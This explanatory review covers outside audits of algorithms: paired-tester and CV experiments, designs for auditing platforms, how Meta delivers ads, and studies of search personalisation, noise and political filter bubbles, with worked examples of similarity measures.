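# Outside audits of ad delivery, online pricing and search personalisation: what they found and how they were done

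## What is an outside audit of an algorithm?

An outside audit of an algorithm is a test of a computer system by people who have no access to the company's code or internal data. The auditors send the system inputs of their own choosing (searches, visits to a shop, advertisements) and record the response. Many researchers call this a black-box audit. Since about 2012, academics, journalists and consumer groups have run such audits on search engines, online shops and advertising platforms, mostly to find out whether these systems treat some people differently from others.

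Auditors work from outside because companies guard their code as a trade secret and seldom let anyone see it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, cite a systematic review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies, only one of which had inspected source code. A good outside experiment can often identify which input changed the result, even if the steps in between stay hidden. Bekavac and Mayer's claim that outside tests can establish how a system behaves but never why is therefore a little too strong.

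### Matched testers and matched CVs

Fair housing groups in the United States have used this method, known as paired testing, to investigate complaints since the 1960s. Two people with equivalent incomes and circumstances approach the same landlord or estate agent, differing only in the trait being tested, such as race. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adapted the method for research, with national studies in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. The 2012 study, summarised in HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), consisted of 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Agents rarely turned well-qualified minority testers away outright, but they mentioned 17% fewer homes to black homebuyers than to matched white testers, and showed them almost 18% fewer.

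Even two white testers would not get identical treatment, because the agent may be busy or someone may have taken the flat an hour before. HUD's researchers therefore report two figures. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the white tester did better. The net measure subtracts the share in which the minority tester did better, on the assumption that luck should favour both sides equally often. In a 2013 HUD study of emailed rental enquiries, the gross measure showed landlords favouring heterosexual couples over gay couples in 15.9% of tests and over lesbian couples in 15.6%. The net figures were smaller, and only the one for gay couples was statistically significant. However, the net measure can understate discrimination, because a landlord who prefers minority tenants cancels out one who rejects them.

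Using human testers creates two further problems. Researchers cannot randomly assign race to a person, and testers usually know the study's purpose, which may affect how they behave. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by using invented CVs. In 2001 and 2002 they sent 4,870 of them in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received four, two stronger and two weaker. At each quality level, the researchers randomly chose which CV would have a distinctively black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and which a distinctively white one, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65% of the CVs with white names and 6.45% of those with black names. The researchers estimated that a white name increased callbacks as much as about eight extra years of experience. Because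 names were assigned at random, differences in skill or schooling cannot explain the gap.

The experiment has limits, which its authors state. It measured callbacks rather than job offers, and it signalled race only through names. Some employers may not have noticed the names, and many black Americans do not have a distinctive one. For 83% of the ads, no applicant got a call. About 8.4% of employers favoured the white applicants and 3.5% favoured the black ones. One employer's choice between two CVs would have proved almost nothing, because the finding appears only when hundreds of choices are added up. A single odd search result or high price also proves almost nothing on its own.

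### Five ways to audit a platform

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying this method to internet platforms. They pointed out that a housing study estimates how common discrimination is among thousands of landlords, none of whom matters much individually, while an audit of Google investigates one company that has every reason to resist. The paper sets out five audit designs, and most later work still uses its vocabulary.

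In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm itself. One precedent dates from 1984, when the US Civil Aeronautics Board required operators of airline reservation systems to disclose, to anyone who asked, the criteria they used to order flights and the weight of each. American Airlines had been using its system, SABRE, to put its own flights at the top of travel agents' screens. A code audit can show which rules and inputs a system contains, but not how those rules affect people when the system runs on live data. Sandvig and colleagues remark that no programmer writes a line that checks for race and then discriminates. Published code may also be incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer traced the recommendation code released by the social network X and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out. A code audit is not an outside audit in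 the sense used here and is included mainly for contrast.

The simplest way to audit an algorithm from outside is to ask users what they saw, or to have them share their searches and results. Auditors now often collect this data through a browser extension, a practice known as data donation. This approach can show what real people saw in ordinary use, but not why they saw it, because users weren't randomly assigned to groups. If poorer users get worse results, the cause may be their income, location, devices or searches. Survey respondents may also misremember what they saw, and people are reluctant to share what they looked up about their health or money.

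A scraping audit uses a script to send a platform many requests and save the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* did this to Netflix in 2014 and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. Scraping can record what a system returns for far more requests than a person could make by hand. Auditors learn little from it about how the system treats different people, because the script does not resemble a person using the platform.

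Sock-puppet audits most closely resemble the tests with matched CVs. The auditor creates accounts or browsers that imitate users, makes them alike except for one trait, and compares what they receive. *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, 2020) applied the housing test online, using browser profiles built to suggest a particular race or gender. Such an audit can show that a trait changed the output for these artificial users, but not whether real people with years of history see the same difference.

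A puppet account that plays an older conservative usually declares a different age from one that plays a young progressive and also clicks on different things, so the auditor cannot tell which difference the platform reacted to. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) separated the two by having AI agents run 1,120 accounts on X, 80 for each of 14 personas. All 80 accounts followed the same instructions on how to react to posts, but randomly chosen groups among them displayed a different age, gender or location to the platform. The average difference between those groups is the effect of the displayed trait under a fixed rule of behaviour. It includes any knock-on effects, since accounts that receive different posts will go on to click on different posts.

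The last design recruits paid or volunteer testers. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five, partly because they expected American computer-crime law to make sock puppets too risky. Their testers could follow a script and even pretend to be someone else. Later auditors have more often wanted to study testers' real accounts. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) presents this as the remedy for the shortcomings of sock puppets, because real users have browsing histories and profiles built up through ordinary use. Audits with recruited users can show that a difference reaches real accounts, but it is hard to attribute that difference to one trait because real people differ in many ways at once.

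### What the systems decide

A search engine takes a query and ranks the results. An online shop or travel app sets a price for each product and chooses the order in which products appear. In both cases the auditor can act as a customer and see the output directly.

Advertising is more complicated because two parties decide who sees an ad. The advertiser chooses an objective, such as visits to a website, and an audience, by location or interests for example. This is ad targeting. The platform then decides who within that audience actually gets the ad, which is ad delivery. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a paper by the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, describes the procedure. When someone is about to scroll past a free advertising slot, the system gathers all the ads whose audience includes that person, calculates a "total value" for each and displays the ad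 with the highest. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, write out the formula:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser is willing to pay for the action it wants. Advertisers usually set a budget, and Meta bids for each user on their behalf. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) describes a further adjustment, called pacing, that keeps a campaign from spending its whole budget in a few days. The estimated action rate is a machine-learning model's prediction of how likely the user is to take the action, based on behaviour such as clicking on an ad, engaging with a page or installing an app. The quality score rates the ad itself, using signals such as how many people hide it and whether its wording is sensational. Meta's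 models control all three numbers, and the advertiser sees none of them.

In a made-up example, a job ad has a bid of $10 and a quality score of 0.05. The model predicts a 1% chance that Ann will click and a 3% chance that Ben will. The ad's value is the bid times the chance of a click, plus the quality score, so it is worth 0.15 for Ann and 0.35 for Ben. If a shoe ad is worth 0.25 for each of them, Ben sees the job ad and Ann sees the shoe ad, although the employer asked to reach both. If the model's predictions differ in the same direction for many women and many men, the job ad will reach mostly men. Meta acknowledges in its own paper that differences in people's interests or activity can affect how ads are distributed even when the targeting looks neutral.

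The audits of these systems depend on keeping a few terms apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalisation | A difference in output caused by who the user is or what the user has done | Two people search for "jaguar", and the one who reads car reviews gets dealers first |
| Noise | Differences in output between identical requests, from causes such as server updates or the company's own random tests | Two new browsers send the same search at the same second, and results three and four change places |
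| Price discrimination | Different prices for the same good, set by who the buyer is and not by what it costs to serve that buyer | A shop asks a new visitor $90 for a suitcase and a regular customer $100 |
| Price steering | Different products, or the same products in a different order, so that some buyers see dearer ones first | Two people look for a hotel in Rome; one sees the expensive ones at the top, though each hotel costs both the same |
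| Dynamic pricing | Prices that change over time with supply, demand or rivals' prices, in principle for all buyers alike | A taxi ride costs everyone more when a concert ends |
| Price test | A company's experiment that gives randomly chosen buyers different prices to learn how they respond | A random half of visitors see $19 and the rest $21 |
| Skew | Over- or under-representation of a group among the people an ad reaches | An ad aimed at equal numbers of men and women goes to an audience that is 70% male |

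A buyer who notices that a friend paid less cannot tell from the two receipts whether the cause was price discrimination, dynamic pricing or a price test, and receipts do not show price steering.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Reports of audits often run together three statements: that outputs differ, that the system caused the difference, and that the difference is unlawful.

The auditor has to show that outputs differ by more than noise. This is easier online than in housing audits, because software can send two identical requests at the same moment (a control pair) and measure how much the answers vary for reasons unrelated to the user.

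Showing that the system caused the difference is harder, and hardest for ads. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, list four possible sources of skew. The advertiser may have targeted a lopsided audience. The platform's algorithm may favour one group because it is optimised for clicks or revenue. The advertiser may have chosen an objective, such as clicks instead of the widest reach, that one group is more likely to fulfil. Other factors may also be responsible, such as more men being online that day or rival advertisers bidding more to reach women. Finding that 70% of an ad's viewers were men does not rule out any of these. Auditors control for most of them by using paired ads, which run at the same time and are aimed at the same audience.

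Even if an audit shows that a platform caused skew, the skew may be legal. Title VII, the American law against employment discrimination, lets an employer prefer applicants who have the qualifications a job requires, so a platform could argue that its algorithm was only finding qualified people. Imana and colleagues add that it is unclear whether Title VII applies to ad platforms. Another American law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what advertisers publish, though an earlier legal analysis of Google's ads argued that this protection may not apply when the platform's algorithm alone causes the skew.

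An audit needs a standard to judge the system against, a condition that *Data Patching* (2026) also sets, but a standard taken from the law may not fit the harm. The European Union's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok for ten days with three pairs of sock puppet accounts, each pair a minor and an adult with the same interests. They found no sign that the ads TikTok sells were targeted at the minors through profiling, but promotional videos by influencers and brands closely followed the minors' interests. The act counts something as an advertisement only if the platform itself is paid to promote it, so the ban does not cover those videos. The researchers ask legislators to widen the definition.

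## How do auditors separate personalised search results from noise?

Two people who type the same words into Google often get different results, and the cause may be noise instead of personalisation. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2013) developed a method for telling the two apart on Google, and later audits of search engines still build on it. An extended version with the same title (Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) added Microsoft's Bing and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users. The researchers ran their searches in 2012 and 2013, so their numbers describe the search engines of that time.

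### Keeping other causes out

In the basic experiment, sock puppet accounts that differ in one trait send the same queries once a day for several days. That trait might explain any differences in their results, but so might four other things. Search engines constantly update their indexes. They run many data centres, whose copies of the index don't always match. They use a visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) to guess their location. They also test altered results on some users to see whether those users click more.

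Hannak and colleagues dealt with the first three by making every account search under the same conditions. All the accounts sent a given query at the same moment, so an index update would affect them equally. Every query went to one fixed Google server address, which kept them all in one data centre. The requests also came from neighbouring IP addresses, so that Google would place all the accounts in the same area. When the researchers rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia, nine received pages full of British links, apparently because Google had the wrong location on file for that block of addresses. Some of these controls came from an earlier paper by Guha, Cheng and Francis, *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems*.

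A search can also influence the next one, which the researchers call the carry-over effect. From a Boston address, they searched Google for "hawaii" and then immediately for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. The second results page listed the Boston shop but also had a link about whether there was a branch in Hawaii. To find out how long the effect lasts, they used two browsers. One searched for "test", waited, and then searched for "touring", while the other searched only for "touring". When the wait was under ten minutes, the two "touring" pages shared on average only seven of ten results, because the first browser was getting pages about Turing tests. After ten minutes the effect disappeared. Other pairs of words gave similar results, and the effect occurred with and without a Google account. Bing and DuckDuckGo showed no carry-over.

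The researchers therefore waited 11 minutes between queries. At that pace, a list of 120 queries takes 22 hours. Carry-over is arguably a brief form of personalisation, since it depends on what the user has just done. Auditors remove it anyway, because otherwise each query's results would depend on its position in the script.

### The control pair

These precautions do not remove noise from the search engine's own random tests, which an outsider cannot switch off. Hannak and colleagues measured this noise by including one extra account in every experiment. To test the effect of gender, for instance, they created a male account, a female account, an account with the gender "other" and a second female account. The two female accounts, with identical settings and behaviour, were the control pair. Auditors of online prices have since used the same control.

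Suppose that in a hypothetical audit, the male account's page differs from a female account's by an average of 1.8 results out of ten over many queries, while the two female accounts' pages differ from each other by 0.7. The auditor can then attribute at most about 1.1 results per page (1.8 minus 0.7) to gender.

The 1.1 is an upper limit because the subtraction removes only causes that also operate within the control pair. If Google mistakenly placed the male account's IP address in another town, the effect of that mistake would be part of the 1.1. The limit is approximate because noise and gender may sometimes change the same result, which then counts only once and makes the remainder slightly too small. The 1.1 is also an average, so the auditor can't use it to identify which links on a particular page were there because of gender.

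### Measuring the difference between two lists

Counting the links that differ between two results pages misses changes in the order of shared links, so auditors usually report one measure of overlap and one of order.

The standard measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of links that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. It runs from 0 for no links in common to 1 for the same links in any order. To compare order, the 2013 paper used edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps needed to turn one list into the other. The 2017 version used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which is the share of all pairs of links that the two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical orders.

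Suppose the control account receives links A, B, C, D and the test account receives A, C, B, E. Three links appear in both lists and five appear in at least one, so the Jaccard index is 3/5, or 0.6. Swapping C and B and replacing E with D turns the test list into the control list, so the edit distance is 2. The three shared links form three pairs. Two are in the same order in both lists and one is reversed, so Kendall's tau for those links is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

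The Jaccard index drops faster than many readers would expect as two pages share fewer links. Two pages of ten links score 9/11, or 0.82, if they share nine links, and 8/12, or 0.67, if they share eight.

Neither the Jaccard index nor edit distance accounts for people mostly looking at the top of the page. Newer audits often add rank-biased overlap, which does. It is a weighted average of the share of links the two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, with each depth counting for less than the one before. If each depth has 0.9 times the weight of the previous one, swapping the first two links of otherwise identical lists lowers the score from 1 to 0.90, while swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it only to 0.995. The auditor chooses this multiplier, and with 0.7 the swap at the top would lower the score to 0.70. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable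 only if both used the same multiplier.

### What real users saw

To find out how much personalisation people encountered, Hannak and colleagues recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and offered each $2. The participants came from 43 American states and were younger than average. They set their browsers to send traffic through the researchers' relay server, then opened a page that automatically ran 80 searches.

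Whenever a participant's query passed through the relay, two scripts, each logged in to a new account with almost no history, sent the same query at the same time. The researchers could then compare the participant's results page with a new account's page, and the two new accounts' pages with each other. The second comparison gave the level of noise.

The researchers compared the pages position by position. Participants' results differed from the new account's more often than the two new accounts' results differed from each other. The gap averaged 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing, and it was statistically significant at every position. These figures include links that only changed position, as well as links that participants didn't see at all. If Google inserts one new link in fourth place, everything below it moves down and also counts as different.

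The amount of personalisation depended heavily on the query. On Google, the most personalised queries included the names of shops such as Gap, Hollister and Home Depot, along with "greece" and "human rights". Factual and health queries such as "what is gout" and "what is lupus" were the least personalised. Bing's most personalised queries included more political ones, such as "tax cuts", while "gap" and "hollister" were among its least personalised. When the researchers read the most personalised Google pages, they found that location explained most of the differences. Participants saw shops in different places, even though every request had reached Google from the researchers' own relay. Google presumably knew where participants lived from their accounts or cookies.

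Some of the 11.7% measured for Google may be an effect of encryption. Google rejected encrypted searches that came through a relay, so participants' searches were unencrypted while those of the new accounts used as controls were encrypted. The 2013 paper calls 11.7% a lower bound, because Google turned off some kinds of personalisation for unencrypted searches. However, the mismatch could also have raised the figure, since encryption differed between participants and controls but not between the two controls. In a pilot test without any personal history, two encrypted browsers had an average Jaccard index of 0.998, while an encrypted and an unencrypted one had 0.95. The researchers considered this difference smaller than the noise, which was true of the order of the links but not of which links appeared. The Bing figure did not have this problem and came from different people, so the two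 figures are poor evidence that Bing personalised more than Google.

### Testing one trait at a time

The researchers created accounts to find out which traits mattered. The accounts ran 120 popular queries every day, for a week in the 2013 version and for up to 30 days in the extended one.

| Trait | How the accounts differed | Google | Bing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login and cookies | Logged in, logged out, or clearing cookies after every request | Same links, in a somewhat different order | Different links and a different order |
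| Location | IP addresses in ten US states | Jaccard index 0.91 | Jaccard index 0.87 |
| Browser and operating system | Five browsers, four operating systems | Nothing beyond noise | Nothing beyond noise |
| Gender and age | As stated in the account's profile | Nothing beyond noise | Nothing beyond noise |
| Search and click history | Searches and clicks typical of 20 demographic groups | Nothing beyond noise | Nothing beyond noise |
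| Browsing history | Visits to websites popular with each group | Nothing beyond noise | Not tested |

Location had a modest effect on which links appeared. Pages from different states had an average Jaccard index of 0.91, which is what would result if half the pages were identical and the other half had one link in ten replaced. Hannak and colleagues overstate the difference when they say that the pages generally differed by one result. The order changed more, with an average edit distance of 2.12. (The 2017 version gives 2.12 for Google and 1.94 for Bing as values of Kendall's tau, which cannot exceed 1, so they are evidently edit distances.) Being logged in to Google also changed the order in about two places, compared with a browser that cleared its cookies.

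Google and Bing rarely changed the top result. On pages from the login and location tests, the first result differed from the control's in 5% of cases on Google and 3% on Bing. The share rose to 33% at seventh place on Google and 26% at eighth place on Bing, partly because a result inserted high on the page shifts everything below it. When Google changed the first result, the new one had usually been second.

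The researchers were surprised to find no effect of history, since Google had said in 2011 that it used people's past searches. Before running the standard list of searches, their test accounts ran 100 searches a day that were typical of some group, such as people of a certain age or income. The interests these searches showed may have been too varied for an algorithm to detect, so the 2017 version added a much simpler signal. On each search engine, ten accounts searched for news 24 times a day for 30 days. Each was assigned one news site and always clicked on that site's link if it appeared in the top ten. The sites' average ranks hardly changed.

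Hannak and colleagues suggest that carry-over may have been the only way history affected results. They also note that their method can detect personalisation but cannot prove its absence, because they might have tested the wrong traits or queries, and longer experiments might have shown larger differences.

A more recent audit did find an effect of history. In *Digital Gatekeeping*, Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) sent bots to Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo in the spring of 2024 with queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict and everyday topics. Some of the bots first visited 20 news pages and kept the cookies. These bots' results varied more than those of bots without a history, although the increase was statistically significant only on Google, where the bots had no accounts. The evidence about history is limited because each bot visited a random selection of pages, so even bots with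 the same profile had different cookies, and because the comparison covered only ten queries. In the comparisons between countries, location, language and history all changed together. The results suggest that the earlier null finding no longer holds for Google. DuckDuckGo seems to have changed too. Its results were essentially the same across American states in the older study, but in 2024 they differed noticeably between countries.

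### Location and distance

Since location mattered most in 2012, some of the same researchers studied it more closely. In *Location, Location, Location* (2015), Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues asked how far apart two people have to be before Google gives them different results. Where people live often correlates with their race, income and politics, so a search engine that personalises by location could end up treating groups differently without using any data on those traits.

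The study used the mobile version of Google, which reads the phone's exact coordinates. The researchers wrote a script to supply coordinates of their choice. To check that Google relied on these rather than on the IP address, they sent the same coordinates from 50 machines around the United States, and 94% of the results were identical. They then searched from 59 points: the centres of 22 states, of 22 counties in Ohio about 100 miles apart, and of 15 voting districts about a mile apart in a single Ohio county. At each point, they sent every query twice at the same moment, so every location had its own control pair.

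The 240 queries included 33 words for local places, such as "hospital" and "KFC", 87 controversial topics and 120 names of politicians. For the topics and politicians, differences in results between locations were close to the level of noise. The main exceptions among politicians were common names such as "Bill Johnson", where Google may not have identified which person the user meant.

For the local queries, between 18% and 34% of results varied with location, and six to ten links changed position after subtracting noise. The differences grew with distance. The largest increase came in moving from comparing voting districts a mile apart to comparing counties 100 miles apart, which added about two changed results and four changes of order per page. The maps that Google puts on such pages accounted for only 18–27% of the differences, and the rest were in ordinary search results.

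The noise was also much heavier for local queries. Two identical requests, sent from the same point at the same moment, often returned substantially different pages. About a quarter of this noise came from maps, mostly because one page had a map and the other didn't. Searches for general words such as "school" were noisier than searches for brand names such as "Starbucks". The researchers found the noise puzzling, since Google knew the user's exact location and should have been able to identify the nearest places. An auditor who sent one request from each of two neighbouring districts could easily have mistaken this noise for personalisation.

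Within the county, some districts received similar results to one another. The researchers examined 25 characteristics of the districts, including income, ethnic composition and education, but none explained the similarity. They concluded that Google did not appear to use demographic features when personalising results by location. Fifteen districts in one county are a small sample, though, and the result doesn't rule out differences between rich and poor areas elsewhere.

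### Noise in current search results

Identical requests now produce much less consistent results than they did in the 2012 tests. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested three Google systems in December 2025: ordinary search results, the AI Overviews that often appear above them, and the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a sample of 100 queries, they sent identical requests at the same time and compared the sources in the responses. For the first two systems, they also varied the city (Austin or Newark) and the device (phone or desktop). The table gives the average Jaccard index.

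| Requests | Ordinary results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Different city | 0.76 | 0.64 | Not tested |
| Different device | 0.69 | 0.55 | Not tested |

Almost all of the difference behind the 0.64 for location in AI Overviews is noise, because two identical requests from one city score only 0.66. Without that baseline in the first row, an auditor might conclude that location has a large influence on which sources people see. Device type had a clearer effect. This doesn't contradict the older finding about browsers, since Hannak and colleagues never compared phones with desktop computers.

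The 0.78 for ordinary results is far below the 0.998 for two encrypted browsers in the 2012 pilot. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the queries were different and Grossman and colleagues collected their results through a commercial service, SerpAPI. But SerpAPI doesn't seem to have caused the noise, because when the researchers ran searches by hand in a signed-in browser, repeated searches agreed only slightly more often.

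*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* also found little effect of location. This 2025 audit ran 528 queries about pregnancy and baby care from five American cities in September 2024. AI Overviews appeared on 91–93% of result pages in each city, and a comparison of 100 queries found no significant differences in content. Neither study provides much evidence about searches for nearby places, whose results varied most with location in 2015.

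With this much noise, a single control pair gives only a rough idea of how far the results of identical requests can differ. Some auditors instead run dozens of identical agents at once. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021) distributed 200 of them among six search engines. *Auditing Source Diversity Bias in Video Search Results Using Virtual Agents* (2021) used 188 agents on five search engines, clearing the browsers and waiting seven minutes between searches to limit carry-over. Using more agents makes a search engine more likely to detect the automation. For a few queries in the video search study, the Russian search engine Yandex returned results to only ten of the 34 agents using it and temporarily banned the others.

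*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-generated search answers on the discussion site Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources, even when the answers were worded similarly. It recommends treating each answer as one draw from a range of possible answers, repeating every query and reporting how much the sources overlap. It also recommends including small communities, because testing only large or popular ones could make the system look more stable than it is.

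In January 2026, Google introduced a kind of personalisation that the older experiments could not have detected. It began letting people choose to have its AI search mode draw on their Gmail and Google Photos accounts, as Bloomberg reported in *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email*. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* gives the example of a family itinerary based on a hotel booking and old holiday pictures. A newly created account has neither, so an audit that relies on such accounts would find nothing. Auditors could recruit people who already use the feature and compare the answers they get with the setting on and off, but they would need to repeat each query several times under both settings to know how much of the difference was noise.

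## Do search engines show people results that match their politics?

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser argued that personalised search engines and social networks tend to show people what fits their views. He described two friends who searched Google for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and got very different results. Pariser worried that people with different politics would end up with different facts.

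Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2019), in *What did you see?*, name four conditions behind this theory. The algorithm selects content for each individual, the selections overlap very little, they differ on political matters, and people rarely use other sources. An audit of a search engine can test the first three. If these hold, a left-wing and a right-wing user who send the same query at the same moment from the same place will get results that differ by more than noise, and each user's results will lean towards that user's own side. An audit that measures only how much the results differ does not test whether they lean this way.

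An audit has to compare results for the same query because people's politics also affect what they type. Someone who searches for "gun rights" and someone who searches for "gun violence" will get different results even from a search engine that has no data about either of them.

### DuckDuckGo's test of Google

In 2018, DuckDuckGo published a test in which 87 people searched Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations". Bach (2018) summarised the results for *Fortune* in *Google’s ‘Filter Bubble’ Can Manipulate Your Search Results, Study Suggests*. Participants saw different results even though DuckDuckGo had controlled for time and location. Some got news sources that others didn't, and some links appeared in very different positions. The results varied just as much when people logged out of Google or used private browsing, which DuckDuckGo took as a sign that Google personalises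 results even for people who try to avoid it.

The test counted differences between people's results but did not measure how much results vary by chance. Suppose Google randomly switched six small features of its results page, such as a news box or an extra link, on or off for every request. There would be 2⁶ = 64 possible pages, and 87 people would on average see about 48 of them, even if Google used no information about those people.

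Noise explains the private browsing result more easily than personalisation does. A private window withholds the user's cookies and login, so the variation should have shrunk if Google had been using those to personalise results. DuckDuckGo's interpretation requires Google to have recognised people in some other way, such as by their IP address or browser characteristics. A control comparing two private windows from the same person would have helped to settle the matter. If they had differed as much as two people's pages did, noise alone could have explained the variation.

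Google told the news site The Verge that search results can change from one second to the next and that it does not use signed-in search history to personalise private searches. It said results can also differ because of data centres, location and recent searches, which it sometimes uses to interpret an ambiguous query. Google and DuckDuckGo both had an interest in the outcome, since DuckDuckGo competes with Google by promising more privacy.

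### What 187 people saw in early 2017

Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, had already collected better evidence. In the weeks around Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, they recruited 187 Americans to fill in a survey and install a browser extension. The extension searched Google for 21 political terms, such as "Trump", "Republican" and "Putin", and for the four searches that Google's autocomplete suggested for each. It ran every query at the same time in a standard window, with the participant's cookies and logins, and in a private window without them.

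The researchers collected 15,337 pairs of pages. They scored personalisation as 1 minus rank-biased overlap, a similarity measure that gives more weight to the top of the page. They based the weights on data about where people click. The first 13 positions get 80.4% of clicks, so those positions made up 80.4% of the score.

They describe the personalisation they found as relatively low. It was 19.3% higher for people who were logged in to Google, and 37.6% higher on 20 January than on 17 February. Over the whole period, Democrats and Republicans received about the same amount. People with a slightly positive or slightly negative opinion of Trump received the most, which is hard to explain. The statistical tests appear to treat thousands of pages from only 187 people as independent observations, so this pattern may well be a coincidence.

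There was no second private window to measure noise, so the scores include noise and overstate the effect of cookies and logins. But both windows used the same internet connection, so the comparison misses most personalisation by location. It also doesn't measure the direction of personalisation, so Democrats and Republicans could have seen equally personalised results that were skewed in opposite directions.

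### Scoring websites by who shares them

*Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) measured the partisan direction of the 187 participants' results by giving each website a score. The researchers used a large panel of Twitter users matched to voter registration records, and compared the proportions of registered Democrats and registered Republicans who had shared links to each site. Scores range from −1 for a site shared only by Democrats to 1 for a site shared only by Republicans, with 0 for a site shared by equal proportions of both. The simplest formula with these properties is the Republican proportion minus the Democratic proportion, divided by their sum. Under this formula, a site shared by 3% of the Republicans and 1% of the Democrats would score (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. The released scores leave out sites with fewer than 50 shares,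 where a few people could have determined the score.

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) used the scores again in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, placing *The New York Times* at −0.26, Fox News at 0.61 and Breitbart at 0.74. They warn that a score of 0 does not mean a site is neutral. The score describes a site's audience, and every article on the site gets the same score. If Google showed liberals a newspaper's liberal columns and conservatives its conservative ones, an audit based on these scores would miss it.

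The researchers score a whole page by averaging the scores of its sites, giving more weight to those near the top. Suppose a page lists three sites that score 0.2, 0 and −0.5, in that order. Their plain average is −0.1. If the first result counts for 50%, the second for 30% and the third for 20%, the weighted average is 0.

In the 2017 data, Robertson and colleagues found little evidence of a filter bubble. But results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so on average Google's ranking shifted a page's lean to the right, as in the example. The lean also varied by query. These patterns might matter politically even if Google showed everyone the same results.

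### Donated results from the German election

The sample of 187 people was small, and most of them disliked Trump. Krafft and colleagues obtained a much larger sample during the German federal election of 2017 through data donation. The magazine *Spiegel Online* helped publicise a browser plug-in that searched Google for seven parties and nine leading politicians at fixed times of day and sent the results to the researchers. People installed it 4,384 times. The first Firefox version mistakenly gave all its users the same ID, so the researchers discarded their data, which made up 34% of the donated links. After further cleaning, they had results from 1,759 users, with about 500 contributing on an average day.

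For each query and time, Krafft and colleagues compared every user's links with every other user's, then subtracted the average number of shared links from the average length of the list. For Alexander Gauland, a leading candidate of the right-wing party AfD, lists averaged 9.06 links and pairs of users shared an average of 7.21, so personalisation could account for at most 1.85 links. This upper limit was between 0.5 and about 2 for all the politicians and higher for parties, up to about 4.5 for the CSU, which runs only in Bavaria. The differences shrank when the researchers limited the comparison to German users, and then to users in Berlin, which suggests that location and language caused many of them.

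The study had no control pairs, and the plug-in ran its searches close enough together that one could affect the next, so these figures are upper limits that include noise. The researchers conclude that filter bubbles were negligible because there was so little room for personalisation. That is reasonable for searches for politicians, where users shared most of their links. It's less convincing for searches for the CSU, where about half the links could differ, and the study did not measure the links' political leaning.

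The researchers also left out the "top stories", the news articles that Google often places above the ordinary results, because some pages had them and others didn't. One would most expect a political slant in news. The audit also affected Google's public statistics, which showed a rise in searches for two of the less famous politicians, Dietmar Bartsch and Katrin Göring-Eckardt, after the plug-in came out.

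### Sock puppets with a political past

Volunteers have real browsing histories, but a researcher cannot assign their politics at random. In *Web Search Personalization during the US 2020 Election*, Matter and Hodler (2025) avoided this problem by giving sock puppets political browsing histories. They ran 150 sock puppets from 22 October 2020 to 8 February 2021, six in each of 25 American cities. Each group of six had two Democrats, two Republicans and two without a party. None had a Google account, but each had a distinctive browser configuration and kept its cookies, so websites could recognise it.

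*Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, describes the puppets' routine. Each partisan puppet had a personal list of ten websites, visited three to five of them a day, and also ran searches typical of its side. The researchers chose websites that one party's supporters linked to far more often than the other's in a set of more than 140 million political tweets. They took the search terms from phrases that one party used unusually often in Congress and on Twitter, keeping only those that people searched for. To check the terms, Matter and Hodler compared states and found that people searched more for the Republican terms where Republicans won more votes, with a correlation of 0.49.

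Every day, all 150 puppets also searched for the same trending election topics, such as "polling station" and, later, "illegal ballots". Two puppets' result pages typically had about six of their eight websites in common. Some of the difference must have been noise, but noise would affect Democratic and Republican puppets equally, so a consistent difference between the two groups within a city would have to come from their histories.

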